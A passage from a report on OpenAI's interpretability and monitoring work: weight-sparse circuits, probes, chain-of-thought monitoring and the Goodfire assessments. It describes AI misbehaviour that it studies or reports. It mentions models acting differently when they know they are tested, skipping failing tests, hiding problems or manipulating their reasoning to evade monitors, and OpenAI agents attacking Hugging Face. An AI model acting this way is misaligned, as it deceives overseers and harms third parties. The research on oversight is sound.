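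Gao and colleagues also suggest building a bridged sparse model for one narrow subject, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model, but they haven't published a test of it.

### Gao's argument, and the case against it

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why its interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team said it was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. It saw some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but "no signs" that the methods would become efficient enough for frontier models.

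The Google DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, but the simple direction worked at least as well as anything from autoencoders. The Google DeepMind team concludes that researchers should try the simplest methods first and judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks.

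Gao replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he said gave his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. He argues that fully understanding a model makes it easier to diagnose a problem when the model's behaviour fits several explanations, as it might if the model were scheming. He compares this to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once that a programmer would otherwise have to test one by one.

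He also argues that future AI may be very different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working. He expects many pragmatic methods to fail at some point.

Gao also disputes the claim that progress in ambitious interpretability can't be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much performance drops. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compares the new circuits with a famous 2022 circuit for the Mary-and-John puzzle that OpenAI used to demonstrate its Transformer Debugger. The older circuit used more than two dozen whole attention heads, with 64 channels each. OpenAI's circuits for tasks he considers about as complex use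 around half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the older circuit came from an existing model, while the new ones came from models built to have small circuits.

His next goal is an "interpretable GPT-1" (the original dates from 2018), which he thinks would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that sparse models can't themselves scale to the frontier and that full understanding might not be possible.

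One commenter on Gao's essay objected to its goal. They argued that an AI system contains far too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. They also considered practical shortcuts unreliable, because models can compensate when researchers remove a part. If the goal were only good but uncertain answers, the commenter didn't see why it should still count as ambitious. They still wanted most of this research to continue.

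A more supportive reply pointed out that pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal, and if developers then train a model to remove the signal, the model may learn to hide the problem. Someone who understands the cause could fix that instead. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to demanding a clear path to usefulness, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful.

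The two sides disagree about whether studying small sparse models will teach researchers something that transfers to dense models, though neither expects anyone to build a frontier model with almost all its weights at zero. OpenAI's evidence for transfer is limited. Sparse and dense models find the same tokens hard to predict, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting points do, but models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The bracket trick is better evidence, though it covers one behaviour in small models trained on code. If the same patterns recur at larger scales, Gao's approach could be useful even if it always requires a lot of compute. Otherwise, Google DeepMind's objection about compute is hard to answer.

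### Releases and follow-up work

OpenAI released the weights and pruned circuits of the paper's sparse models, along with code for viewing the circuits. This is more than it released for GPT-4's features, and outside researchers can run and change the sparse models. Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* lets visitors browse one of the models. OpenAI's forum post describes the code as a "fully featured implementation", but Drori has published another version, which Drori says adds the pruning algorithm and bridge training and trains about three times faster.

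The ICML machine-learning conference lists *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as a 2026 poster. A limited search found no newer OpenAI paper on sparse weights, so the published follow-up has come from outside OpenAI.

The most detailed is *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026). OpenAI had looked at the weights in circuits for chosen tasks, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether single weights make sense across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied. If the description is good, keeping the weight there should restore nearly all of the lost performance in those places and almost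 none elsewhere.

They checked the descriptions on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 0.4% |

One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers. The study found separate roles for several of its nine input weights, such as handling one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. Another weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

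Sparse training clearly helps here, but even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some of them may respond to meanings that a short function about nearby tokens can't express. The percentages depend on which language model writes the descriptions. They differed by up to 30 points in one comparison, although the four models ranked in the same order.

Like OpenAI's 2023 neuron scores, the test can let overly general descriptions pass, because it does not penalize restoring the weight where it has no effect. The study rejects descriptions that apply to more than half of the text, but many of the remaining ones could still be too broad. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

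Other researchers have started using sparse training to study interpretability itself. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It compared models ranging from fully dense to 90% zeros, far less sparse than OpenAI's 99.9%, to see how sparsity affects the circuits that researchers report. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), from October, presents a sparse model as a controlled testbed for interpretability methods, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for a more efficient way to extract circuits from a model.

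## How does OpenAI use model internals to check its own systems?

OpenAI's published work on model internals has mostly used models that researchers built or altered for the purpose, such as tiny weight-sparse networks and copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice. The company has published much less about looking inside models that it is about to release or already uses. By October 2026, OpenAI described activation probes as one layer of its monitoring. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company's "primary bet" had been on reading the text in which its models reason. In November, OpenAI agreed to bring in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company that it had earlier discussed buying.

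### How a probe differs from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers need a known target and labelled examples of it to train an activation probe, but they can train a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled activations and then work out what its latents mean.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains probes with an imaginary three-neuron model. A researcher has the model process text about cats in various contexts and averages the activations to get (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from (0, 0, 0) to that point is a direction for cats, and the researcher can score new text by the dot product of its activations with that direction.

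This simple version goes wrong if a neuron is active on almost everything. Suppose the average for text without cats is (0.6, 0, 0.05). Subtracting it from the cat average leaves (0.2, 0, 0.3), which gives the third neuron more weight than the first. The difference matters for these two invented texts:

| Text | Activations | Score from the cat average | Score from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
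| A cat asleep on a wall | (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Minutes of a meeting | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The cat average wrongly ranks the meeting above the cat, but the difference ranks them correctly. A trained probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, plus a constant, and training fits them all to the labelled examples.

A probe is also much smaller than a sparse autoencoder. If a model's residual stream had 10,000 numbers, a probe would have 10,001 fitted values, while an autoencoder with 16 million latents would have about 320 billion. Each latent needs one direction for the encoder and another for the decoder.

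But a probe finds only what its labels describe. One that detects violence can't reveal that a model has started to flatter its users.

Tillman and Mossing's 2025 comparison of the two was a research experiment, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI runs on its products.

### Why OpenAI reads the chain of thought

OpenAI can also check a reasoning model without access to its activations, by having people or other models read its chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave.

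Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the text reflects the reasoning behind the answer. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak gave two reasons to expect that it often does. First, transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the model can do before it produces the next token. To do a long multiplication, for example, it can write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to.

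Pachocki argues that training gives a reasoning model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, because OpenAI rewards the outcome and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. If a model wrote "I'll skip the failing test" and then did so, penalising it for the sentence could teach it to omit the sentence and still skip the test. Leaving the reasoning unsupervised keeps it useful as evidence, much like the validation methods Leike asked for in 2023, which developers would keep out of training.

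Pachocki says this is also why OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Hiding the text protected it from pressure to supervise its contents. He acknowledges that OpenAI also wanted to prevent distillation (training another model on the first one's output), which is commercially convenient, but says that keeping the reasoning monitorable was explicitly the bigger priority.

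In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI said that checking a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI (including Pachocki), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommended more work on the approach but warned that it misses some misbehaviour.

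Pachocki claims only that chain-of-thought monitoring can track the extra ability a model gains by reasoning in words, so it can miss behavior that doesn't depend on that reasoning. A model that writes insecure code out of habit doesn't need to plan it, so its chain of thought might contain nothing suspicious. Activations could in principle still carry a trace of the habit, which is one reason to look at both activations and the chain of thought.

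### What changed in 2026

In November 2025, Korbak listed four ways developers could lose the ability to read models' reasoning. The reasoning could drift away from readable English. Training could put direct pressure on the reasoning text or affect it indirectly. Models could also begin to reason in latent space, working through problems in vectors instead of words.

Ten months later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", according to its own evaluations. He gave three causes:

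- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line it was trying to keep.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

Mixing reasoning with supervised messages is close to what Korbak feared about training pressure. Improvements in pretraining are harder to avoid. They would weaken the method even if OpenAI never supervised the reasoning, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down leaves a monitor little to read.

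Pachocki gives no figures in the essay for how far monitoring has declined, but he still calls it critical for studying the Astra models, OpenAI's newest at the time. He hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will help restore it. He also sees great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring, by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. He writes that OpenAI is actively pursuing these ideas, but he still expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

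### Pachocki on interpretability

Pachocki doesn't use the word "interpretability" in the essay or mention sparse autoencoders or weight-sparse models. He comes closest to the subject in a comparison with neuroscience, where he writes that researchers can discover "various insights about little mechanisms" inside an AI system, but that its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand".

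He also doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore says that testing whether alignment techniques have worked is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

Gao starts from similar uncertainty but gives priority to fully understanding small models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants monitors that work on the next generation of models, and a probe may be useful for that even if nobody can explain the computation behind the property it detects. He didn't include understanding models' circuits when he set out the company's main approach to checking them, though he doesn't criticise Gao's work and the two approaches are compatible.

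### The Goodfire talks

Goodfire builds tools for examining and changing the internals of AI models. It was less than a year old when it raised $50 million in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic was one of the investors. Goodfire's platform, Ember, is meant to let customers find concepts inside a model and use them to adjust its behaviour. The company also works on scientific models, including one trained on DNA.

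In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described several conversations that summer between OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, and the startup Goodfire. At the time, OpenAI's staff were scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In the best-known breach, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

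The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, also relayed from the report that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was over four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation from its February funding round. The talks ended without a purchase because Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run.

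Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata is now at Goodfire, and his research helped attract Altman to the company. He previously did interpretability research at OpenAI, where he had the initial idea for its 2023 project on explaining neurons with GPT-4.

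### What Goodfire will do inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. All four evaluate AI models for safety risks or study how the models work. Transluce earlier used OpenAI's scoring method to train a better neuron explainer, but its task here is to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

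Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use its platform to analyse model internals. OpenAI says the main objective is to monitor training runs, debug models and improve alignment, according to a description thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. IT之家 reports that Goodfire calls the focus "model forensics". The researchers will check internal signals during training for known risks and unexpected behaviour, including problems that ordinary monitoring might miss.

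Unlike OpenAI's published autoencoder work, this work will take place during training. Wang and colleagues examined models after short fine-tuning that they had designed to go wrong, while Goodfire's researchers will watch real training runs without knowing in advance whether there is a problem to find.

The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

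Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and objects that nobody has explained what its promised "deep access" means. OpenAI says that, depending on the evaluation, assessors in the programme can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data.

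### Did OpenAI need expertise or an outside opinion?

OpenAI may have turned to Goodfire because it lacked enough interpretability expertise of its own. The price it discussed is strong evidence that it wanted something it didn't have, and its staff were struggling to explain their own systems' behaviour during the talks. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of OpenAI's interpretability effort, and that many of its staff helped pioneer sparse autoencoders and automated explanations, the two methods behind OpenAI's results of 2023 and 2024. The agreement also resembles a service for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Thezvi wrote that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", while welcoming the extra help.

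But OpenAI still had interpretability researchers, who were publishing new methods as late as December 2025. It may have wanted more of them, or a platform ready to use on large training runs. A company might also pay a high price to keep a supplier from a rival, although none of the reports gives that as a motive.

OpenAI may instead have wanted outside assessors. After Anthropic promised in September to admit independent evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. On the day of the announcement, Altman said that "getting an outside opinion" on safety work would become increasingly important, according to Boise State Public Radio's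 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Critics said the assessors' access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Thezvi adds that none of the programme's four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire is closer to a supplier than an independent assessor, even compared with the others in the programme, because it will help fix the models it examines.

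The proposed purchase is the best reason to think that OpenAI wanted Goodfire's expertise more than its independent scrutiny. Owning Goodfire would have given OpenAI its researchers and tools, but they could no longer have offered an outside opinion. After Goodfire declined, OpenAI could get some of the same help through the assessment programme, which also counted towards its promises on independent scrutiny. Goodfire remained free to sell to OpenAI's competitors.

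## Was the later work on the scale of the earlier work?

OpenAI's interpretability work after June 2024 was smaller on some measures and larger on others. The largest autoencoder it has published since then has an eighth as many latents as the one for GPT-4, but was trained on more than three times as much text. In 2025 OpenAI published at least as many interpretability papers and tools as in the two previous years combined, and about as many people wrote them. But searches found no study of the internals of a named OpenAI product newer than GPT-4o. The weight-sparse models are also tiny.

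### OpenAI's publications, 2023 to 2026

The table lists each paper, post or tool OpenAI published in these years that is mainly about the internals of a language model, meaning its neurons, activations, latents or weights. A paper, its announcement and any later conference version count as one entry. The entries come from OpenAI's research pages, its alignment blog and the reference lists of its papers.

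The rule leaves out research on reading chains of thought, personal essays such as Gao's and Pachocki's, and alignment work that deals only with behaviour. For example, the table omits *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits and measured the gains on dozens of benchmarks.

| Publication | Authors | Model studied | Units | Training tokens | Compute | Released |
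|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, May 2023: neuron explanations | 10 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | Does not apply | Not disclosed | Code and all the explanations |
| Mossing and colleagues, March 2024: Transformer Debugger | 11 | GPT-2 small | Neurons, attention heads and latents | Not found | Not disclosed | The tool and example texts |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024: GPT-4 features | 9 | GPT-4 | 16 million latents | 40 billion | Probably under 0.1% of GPT-4's pretraining | Code, GPT-2 autoencoders, a website for the GPT-4 latents |
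| Tillman and Mossing, April 2025: monitoring | 2 | GPT-4o | About 512,000 latents | 136 billion | Not disclosed | None found |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2025: persona latents | 11 | GPT-4o | 2.1 million latents | 136 billion | Not disclosed | A code repository with details of the datasets |
| Gao and colleagues, November 2025: weight-sparse models | 6 | New small models | Single weights | About 35 billion | 100 to 1,000 times that of an equally able dense model | Model weights, circuits, viewing code |
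| Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025: attribution | 2 | Not disclosed | About 2 million latents | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None found |
| Dupré la Tour, December 2025: assistant latents | 1 | GPT-4o | About 2 million latents | Same autoencoder as in June | Not disclosed | None found |

The author count for the persona paper is from June 2025. The October 2025 version names nine.

### Fewer latents, more text

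The autoencoder for GPT-4 was trained on about 2,400 tokens per latent, while the one Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o was trained on about 65,000.

An autoencoder trained on too little text falls short of its best performance. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 136 billion tokens, more than the roughly 19 to 76 billion that an autoencoder that size should need on the trend Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

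The later autoencoder therefore probably finished training, while the earlier one did not, according to its developers. This estimate assumes that GPT-4o's activations follow the same trend as GPT-4's and that training on longer passages doesn't change that trend.

An autoencoder with fewer latents can use more of them at once, and the GPT-4o autoencoder kept 64 active on each token. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives the same reconstruction error, 0.30, for 2.1 million latents with 64 active as for 16.8 million with 32 active. These are predictions for GPT-4, so they don't establish how well the GPT-4o autoencoder worked, but they suggest that the difference in the number of latents exaggerates the difference in quality.

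A smaller autoencoder captures fewer rare concepts because it has fewer latents. In 2024, OpenAI thought a complete map of a frontier model might need billions of features, far more than either autoencoder has.

About 2 million latents were often enough to find the concepts OpenAI's safety researchers were looking for. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues applied their comparison method to the copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They found one latent that activates on conversations in which one character lies to another, and a second that activates on descriptions of crimes. In tests, adding either one to the ordinary GPT-4o made it more likely to claim to have answers that required tools it lacked, remove safety checks, and invent facts about events after its training data ended.

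Gao and colleagues had already found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children in a GPT-2 autoencoder with only 131,072 latents. They started from a prompt they had written and looked for the latents that most affected the model's prediction of the next word. This kind of search works when the researcher knows what to look for and the concept is common enough to have a latent.

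In 2024 Gao and colleagues also hoped that greater scale would give more of GPT-4's latents a single clear meaning. They explained in a footnote that they meant both more latents and more training tokens. The published autoencoders from 2025 were trained on more tokens but did not have more latents.

### What the runs cost

OpenAI has disclosed very little about compute, but its papers allow a rough comparison of the two big autoencoders. According to Gao and colleagues, much of the work in training goes into calculating a value for every latent on every token, because the later steps can skip the inactive ones. That work is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens:

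- GPT-4, 2024: 16.8 million × 40 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁷
- GPT-4o, 2025: 2.1 million × 136 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷

By this measure, the later run took a little over 40% as much work as the earlier one, if the two models' residual streams have the same number of dimensions. OpenAI hasn't published that number for either model.

The researchers also have to run the language model to get its activations. GPT-4o processed 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-4, but through only the first half of its layers rather than five sixths of them, which makes about twice as many passes through a layer. Compute did not fall eightfold along with the number of latents, and the total for 2025 could be lower or higher than for 2024, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute a layer of either model takes.

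The neuron explanations of 2023 were probably much cheaper. At EleutherAI's estimate of about 13 cents per feature for earlier explanation methods, explaining all 307,200 neurons would have cost around $40,000. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, since OpenAI's own costs in 2023 may have been different.

The weight-sparse models use a lot of compute for what they can do, but they're so small that the total compute may still have been modest. Gao and colleagues don't give a total.

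### How close the models were to OpenAI's best

Before OpenAI extracted features from GPT-4, its published interpretability work was on old models. OpenAI explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, when GPT-4 was already out. The 2024 Transformer Debugger used a smaller version of GPT-2.

OpenAI published its GPT-4 features in June 2024, 15 months after releasing the model and about three weeks after GPT-4o replaced it as the company's newest. Wang and colleagues published their persona paper on GPT-4o a year later, when that model had been out for 13 months. The two studies were therefore about equally current, judging by the age of the model.

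The gap in ability was probably wider in 2025, because by then OpenAI was selling reasoning models such as o3. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, to give bad answers, but they studied it through its behaviour and chain of thought, and used the autoencoder only on GPT-4o.

It's harder to say what happened after that, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't name the model they studied in their December 2025 post, which used GPT-5 to judge the answers. If they were studying a version of GPT-5, it would be the most current model in the table. By late 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as the most capable models it had released, and searches found no published study of their internals. Goodfire's researchers are due to examine models during training, but OpenAI announced that only in November 2026.

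The weight-sparse models are much further from the frontier. When OpenAI announced them, it said that large parts of their computation remained unexplained, even though they are far smaller than frontier models. Each layer has thousands of units, while a large autoencoder has millions of latents. Gao and colleagues suggest that making the models closer in width to an autoencoder might help separate the concepts that still share units.

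They acknowledge that it is uncertain what would happen with larger models. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be very large and complicated, and they think researchers may need automated interpretability to understand them. This would return to the approach OpenAI began with in 2023, now applied to circuits. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

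OpenAI's research on circuits is much smaller in scale than its 2024 work. OpenAI chose this scale because no one knows how to find circuits this complete in a large model. As a result, its most ambitious interpretability project in 2025 was about models that nobody uses.

### People and publications

The three publications from 2023 and 2024 had 15 different authors in total. The five from 2025 also had 15, using the October version of the persona paper, or at most 17 using the June version. The number of authors did not fall because new people replaced most of the earlier ones, with only Gao, Mossing, Tillman and Dupré la Tour appearing in both groups.

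Author counts don't show how much time each person spent on the work. Sutskever and Leike co-authored two of the early publications, though each had a much wider job at the company, and several of the persona paper's authors may have worked mainly on other things. Wang and colleagues thank the interpretability, evaluations and model safety teams in their acknowledgements, which suggests that the project reached beyond interpretability.

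OpenAI had one entry in 2023, two in 2024 and five in 2025. The 2025 count overstates the increase, because two of the five are short posts on the alignment blog, which OpenAI launched only in December 2025. Excluding them, OpenAI published three papers in 2025, compared with two papers and a tool in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Searches found no 2026 work that meets the counting rule, but this zero is the least certain figure. The nine newest items on OpenAI's research page in early November 2026 included a benchmark for laboratory biology, a new image model and *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The last might discuss activations, but it is about detecting misalignment in general. OpenAI's persona and weight-sparse papers appeared at conferences in 2026, but both reported results from 2025.

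OpenAI still had an interpretability team in March 2026, when a job board carried its advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026). The job was to develop a research plan in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. The advertisement mentions using a model's representations to understand its behaviour, which matches the autoencoder work, and engineering models to have more understandable representations, which matches the weight-sparse models. OpenAI was therefore apparently still recruiting for both kinds of work.

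### What outsiders could use

OpenAI's release practices changed less than any other part of the work. Both before and after the dissolution, outsiders could run experiments on OpenAI's small models but not on its large ones. OpenAI kept the GPT-4 autoencoder private, and searches found no release of the GPT-4o one. The weight-sparse release was more useful in one respect, since outside researchers soon used it to test single weights and could not run equivalent tests on either large autoencoder.

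### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

If the dissolution had reduced OpenAI's output, the company would probably have lost ground to competitors that kept their teams. The reference lists in OpenAI's papers name every author, so they allow a rough comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of a major paper, 2023 | 10, on neuron explanations | 25, on a one-layer model's features | No figure |
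| Authors of a major paper, 2024 | 9, on GPT-4 | 22, on Claude 3 Sonnet | 8, on Gated autoencoders |
| Authors of a major paper, 2025 | 11, on persona latents | 27, on circuit tracing | No figure |
| Largest autoencoder, 2024 | 16 million latents | 34 million latents | About 1 million latents |

Anthropic's papers had roughly two and a half times as many authors as OpenAI's in all three years. Companies differ in whom they credit, so the exact ratio means little. But the gap already existed in 2023, when the Superalignment team was new, and it didn't widen much after OpenAI dissolved the team.

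Anthropic changed what its researchers worked on more than OpenAI did. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a circuit-tracing method that connects features in different layers into a graph showing how they led to a particular output. Gao and colleagues say the method produces circuits for a variety of behaviours in models that customers use. They also say it can't fully explain how attention heads choose which tokens to read, and that its general map of connections between features is so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit. A later Anthropic paper made progress on attention, but Gao and colleagues say its circuits usually aren't simple either.

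In 2025, Anthropic accepted partial explanations of large models, while OpenAI used small models and explained three behaviours almost completely. Anthropic's earlier lead in staff may explain some of the large gap in model size. But OpenAI's researchers also had a reason not to follow Anthropic's approach. They argue that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect which features the researchers chose, not only what the model does.

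Anthropic also kept publishing regularly. Its researchers had been sharing informal monthly notes since at least January 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI had a blog for similar notes. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a project on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation, by researchers in the company's fellows programme. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described an Anthropic interpretability team whose stated goal was understanding how language models work internally, as a foundation for safety.

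Google DeepMind is a better comparison for the size of the autoencoders. Its April 2024 paper on Gated autoencoders had eight authors, about as many as OpenAI's paper that June. DeepMind then publicly released its Gemma Scope autoencoders, while OpenAI never released any for models of that size. DeepMind's work was more useful to other researchers, but OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was closer to the frontier, because the Gemma models are much smaller than Google's flagship Gemini models.

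OpenAI's retreat from the scale of its 16-million-latent autoencoder should not be attributed entirely to the departures. DeepMind's interpretability team was not dissolved, yet in March 2025 it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing test results. A large research group could therefore lose interest in the method without losing its leaders.

But DeepMind's decision can't have determined the size of OpenAI's autoencoders either, at least not by itself. Tillman and Mossing published results from an autoencoder trained on 136 billion tokens a month after DeepMind's announcement, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun training it before then. OpenAI's researchers may have had doubts of their own, or just found 2 million latents more convenient. Testing a latent's effect on behaviour means generating and grading many answers, and Wang and colleagues could do that for only 1,000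 of theirs.

The purpose of the autoencoders had changed as well. In an online exchange that Sam Marks of Anthropic reposted, Neel Nanda of DeepMind said the original hopes were that autoencoders would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break a model down completely. Nanda said his team had tested the last two hopes, and that the first was a weaker claim but still promising. Marks disagreed that the team's experiments had tested the last two.

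OpenAI's 2025 projects needed only the first hope to be true. To learn why a model has turned malicious, researchers need only the few latents behind the change. They don't need a complete list of the model's concepts, which would require as many latents as possible, and this may be the simplest explanation for the smaller autoencoders.

The departures could still help explain why OpenAI didn't do what Anthropic did. Anthropic's researchers had access to the same reasons to doubt autoencoders, yet they went on to trace circuits in production models, in work with 27 authors. OpenAI published nothing comparable. But there are only three companies to compare, and OpenAI already had the smaller team in 2023, so the evidence can't separate the effect of losing its leaders from that of existing differences in size and priorities.

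### Unpublished work, and a possible one-off

Publications are a poor record of what a company does internally, as the quiet months before April 2025 showed. Wang and colleagues thank Gao and five others for "technical advice and foundational infrastructure work", so some of the group was building tools that did not get their own paper. OpenAI could have larger autoencoders on newer models today, and might prefer not to publish them because they would reveal something about its products. It could equally have stopped this work, and the table would look the same in either case.

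The 16-million-latent run is also an awkward benchmark for later work, because OpenAI may never have meant to repeat it. Gao and colleagues write that they trained it "to demonstrate the scalability of our approach", which didn't require a second run once the first had worked. But they also suggest combining autoencoders with mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a network for each input, to train "much larger autoencoders". OpenAI hasn't published an attempt to train a larger one.

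If the GPT-4 run was a demonstration, it is fairer to compare the later work with the autoencoders that the group used for its everyday experiments in 2024. Many of those had 131,072 latents or fewer, and the largest GPT-2 autoencoder in its tests of dead latents had about 2 million. The 2.1 million latents that OpenAI used for GPT-4o in 2025 were at the top of that range. GPT-4o is also a far bigger model than GPT-2, and its autoencoder was trained on several times as much text as the GPT-4 run used.
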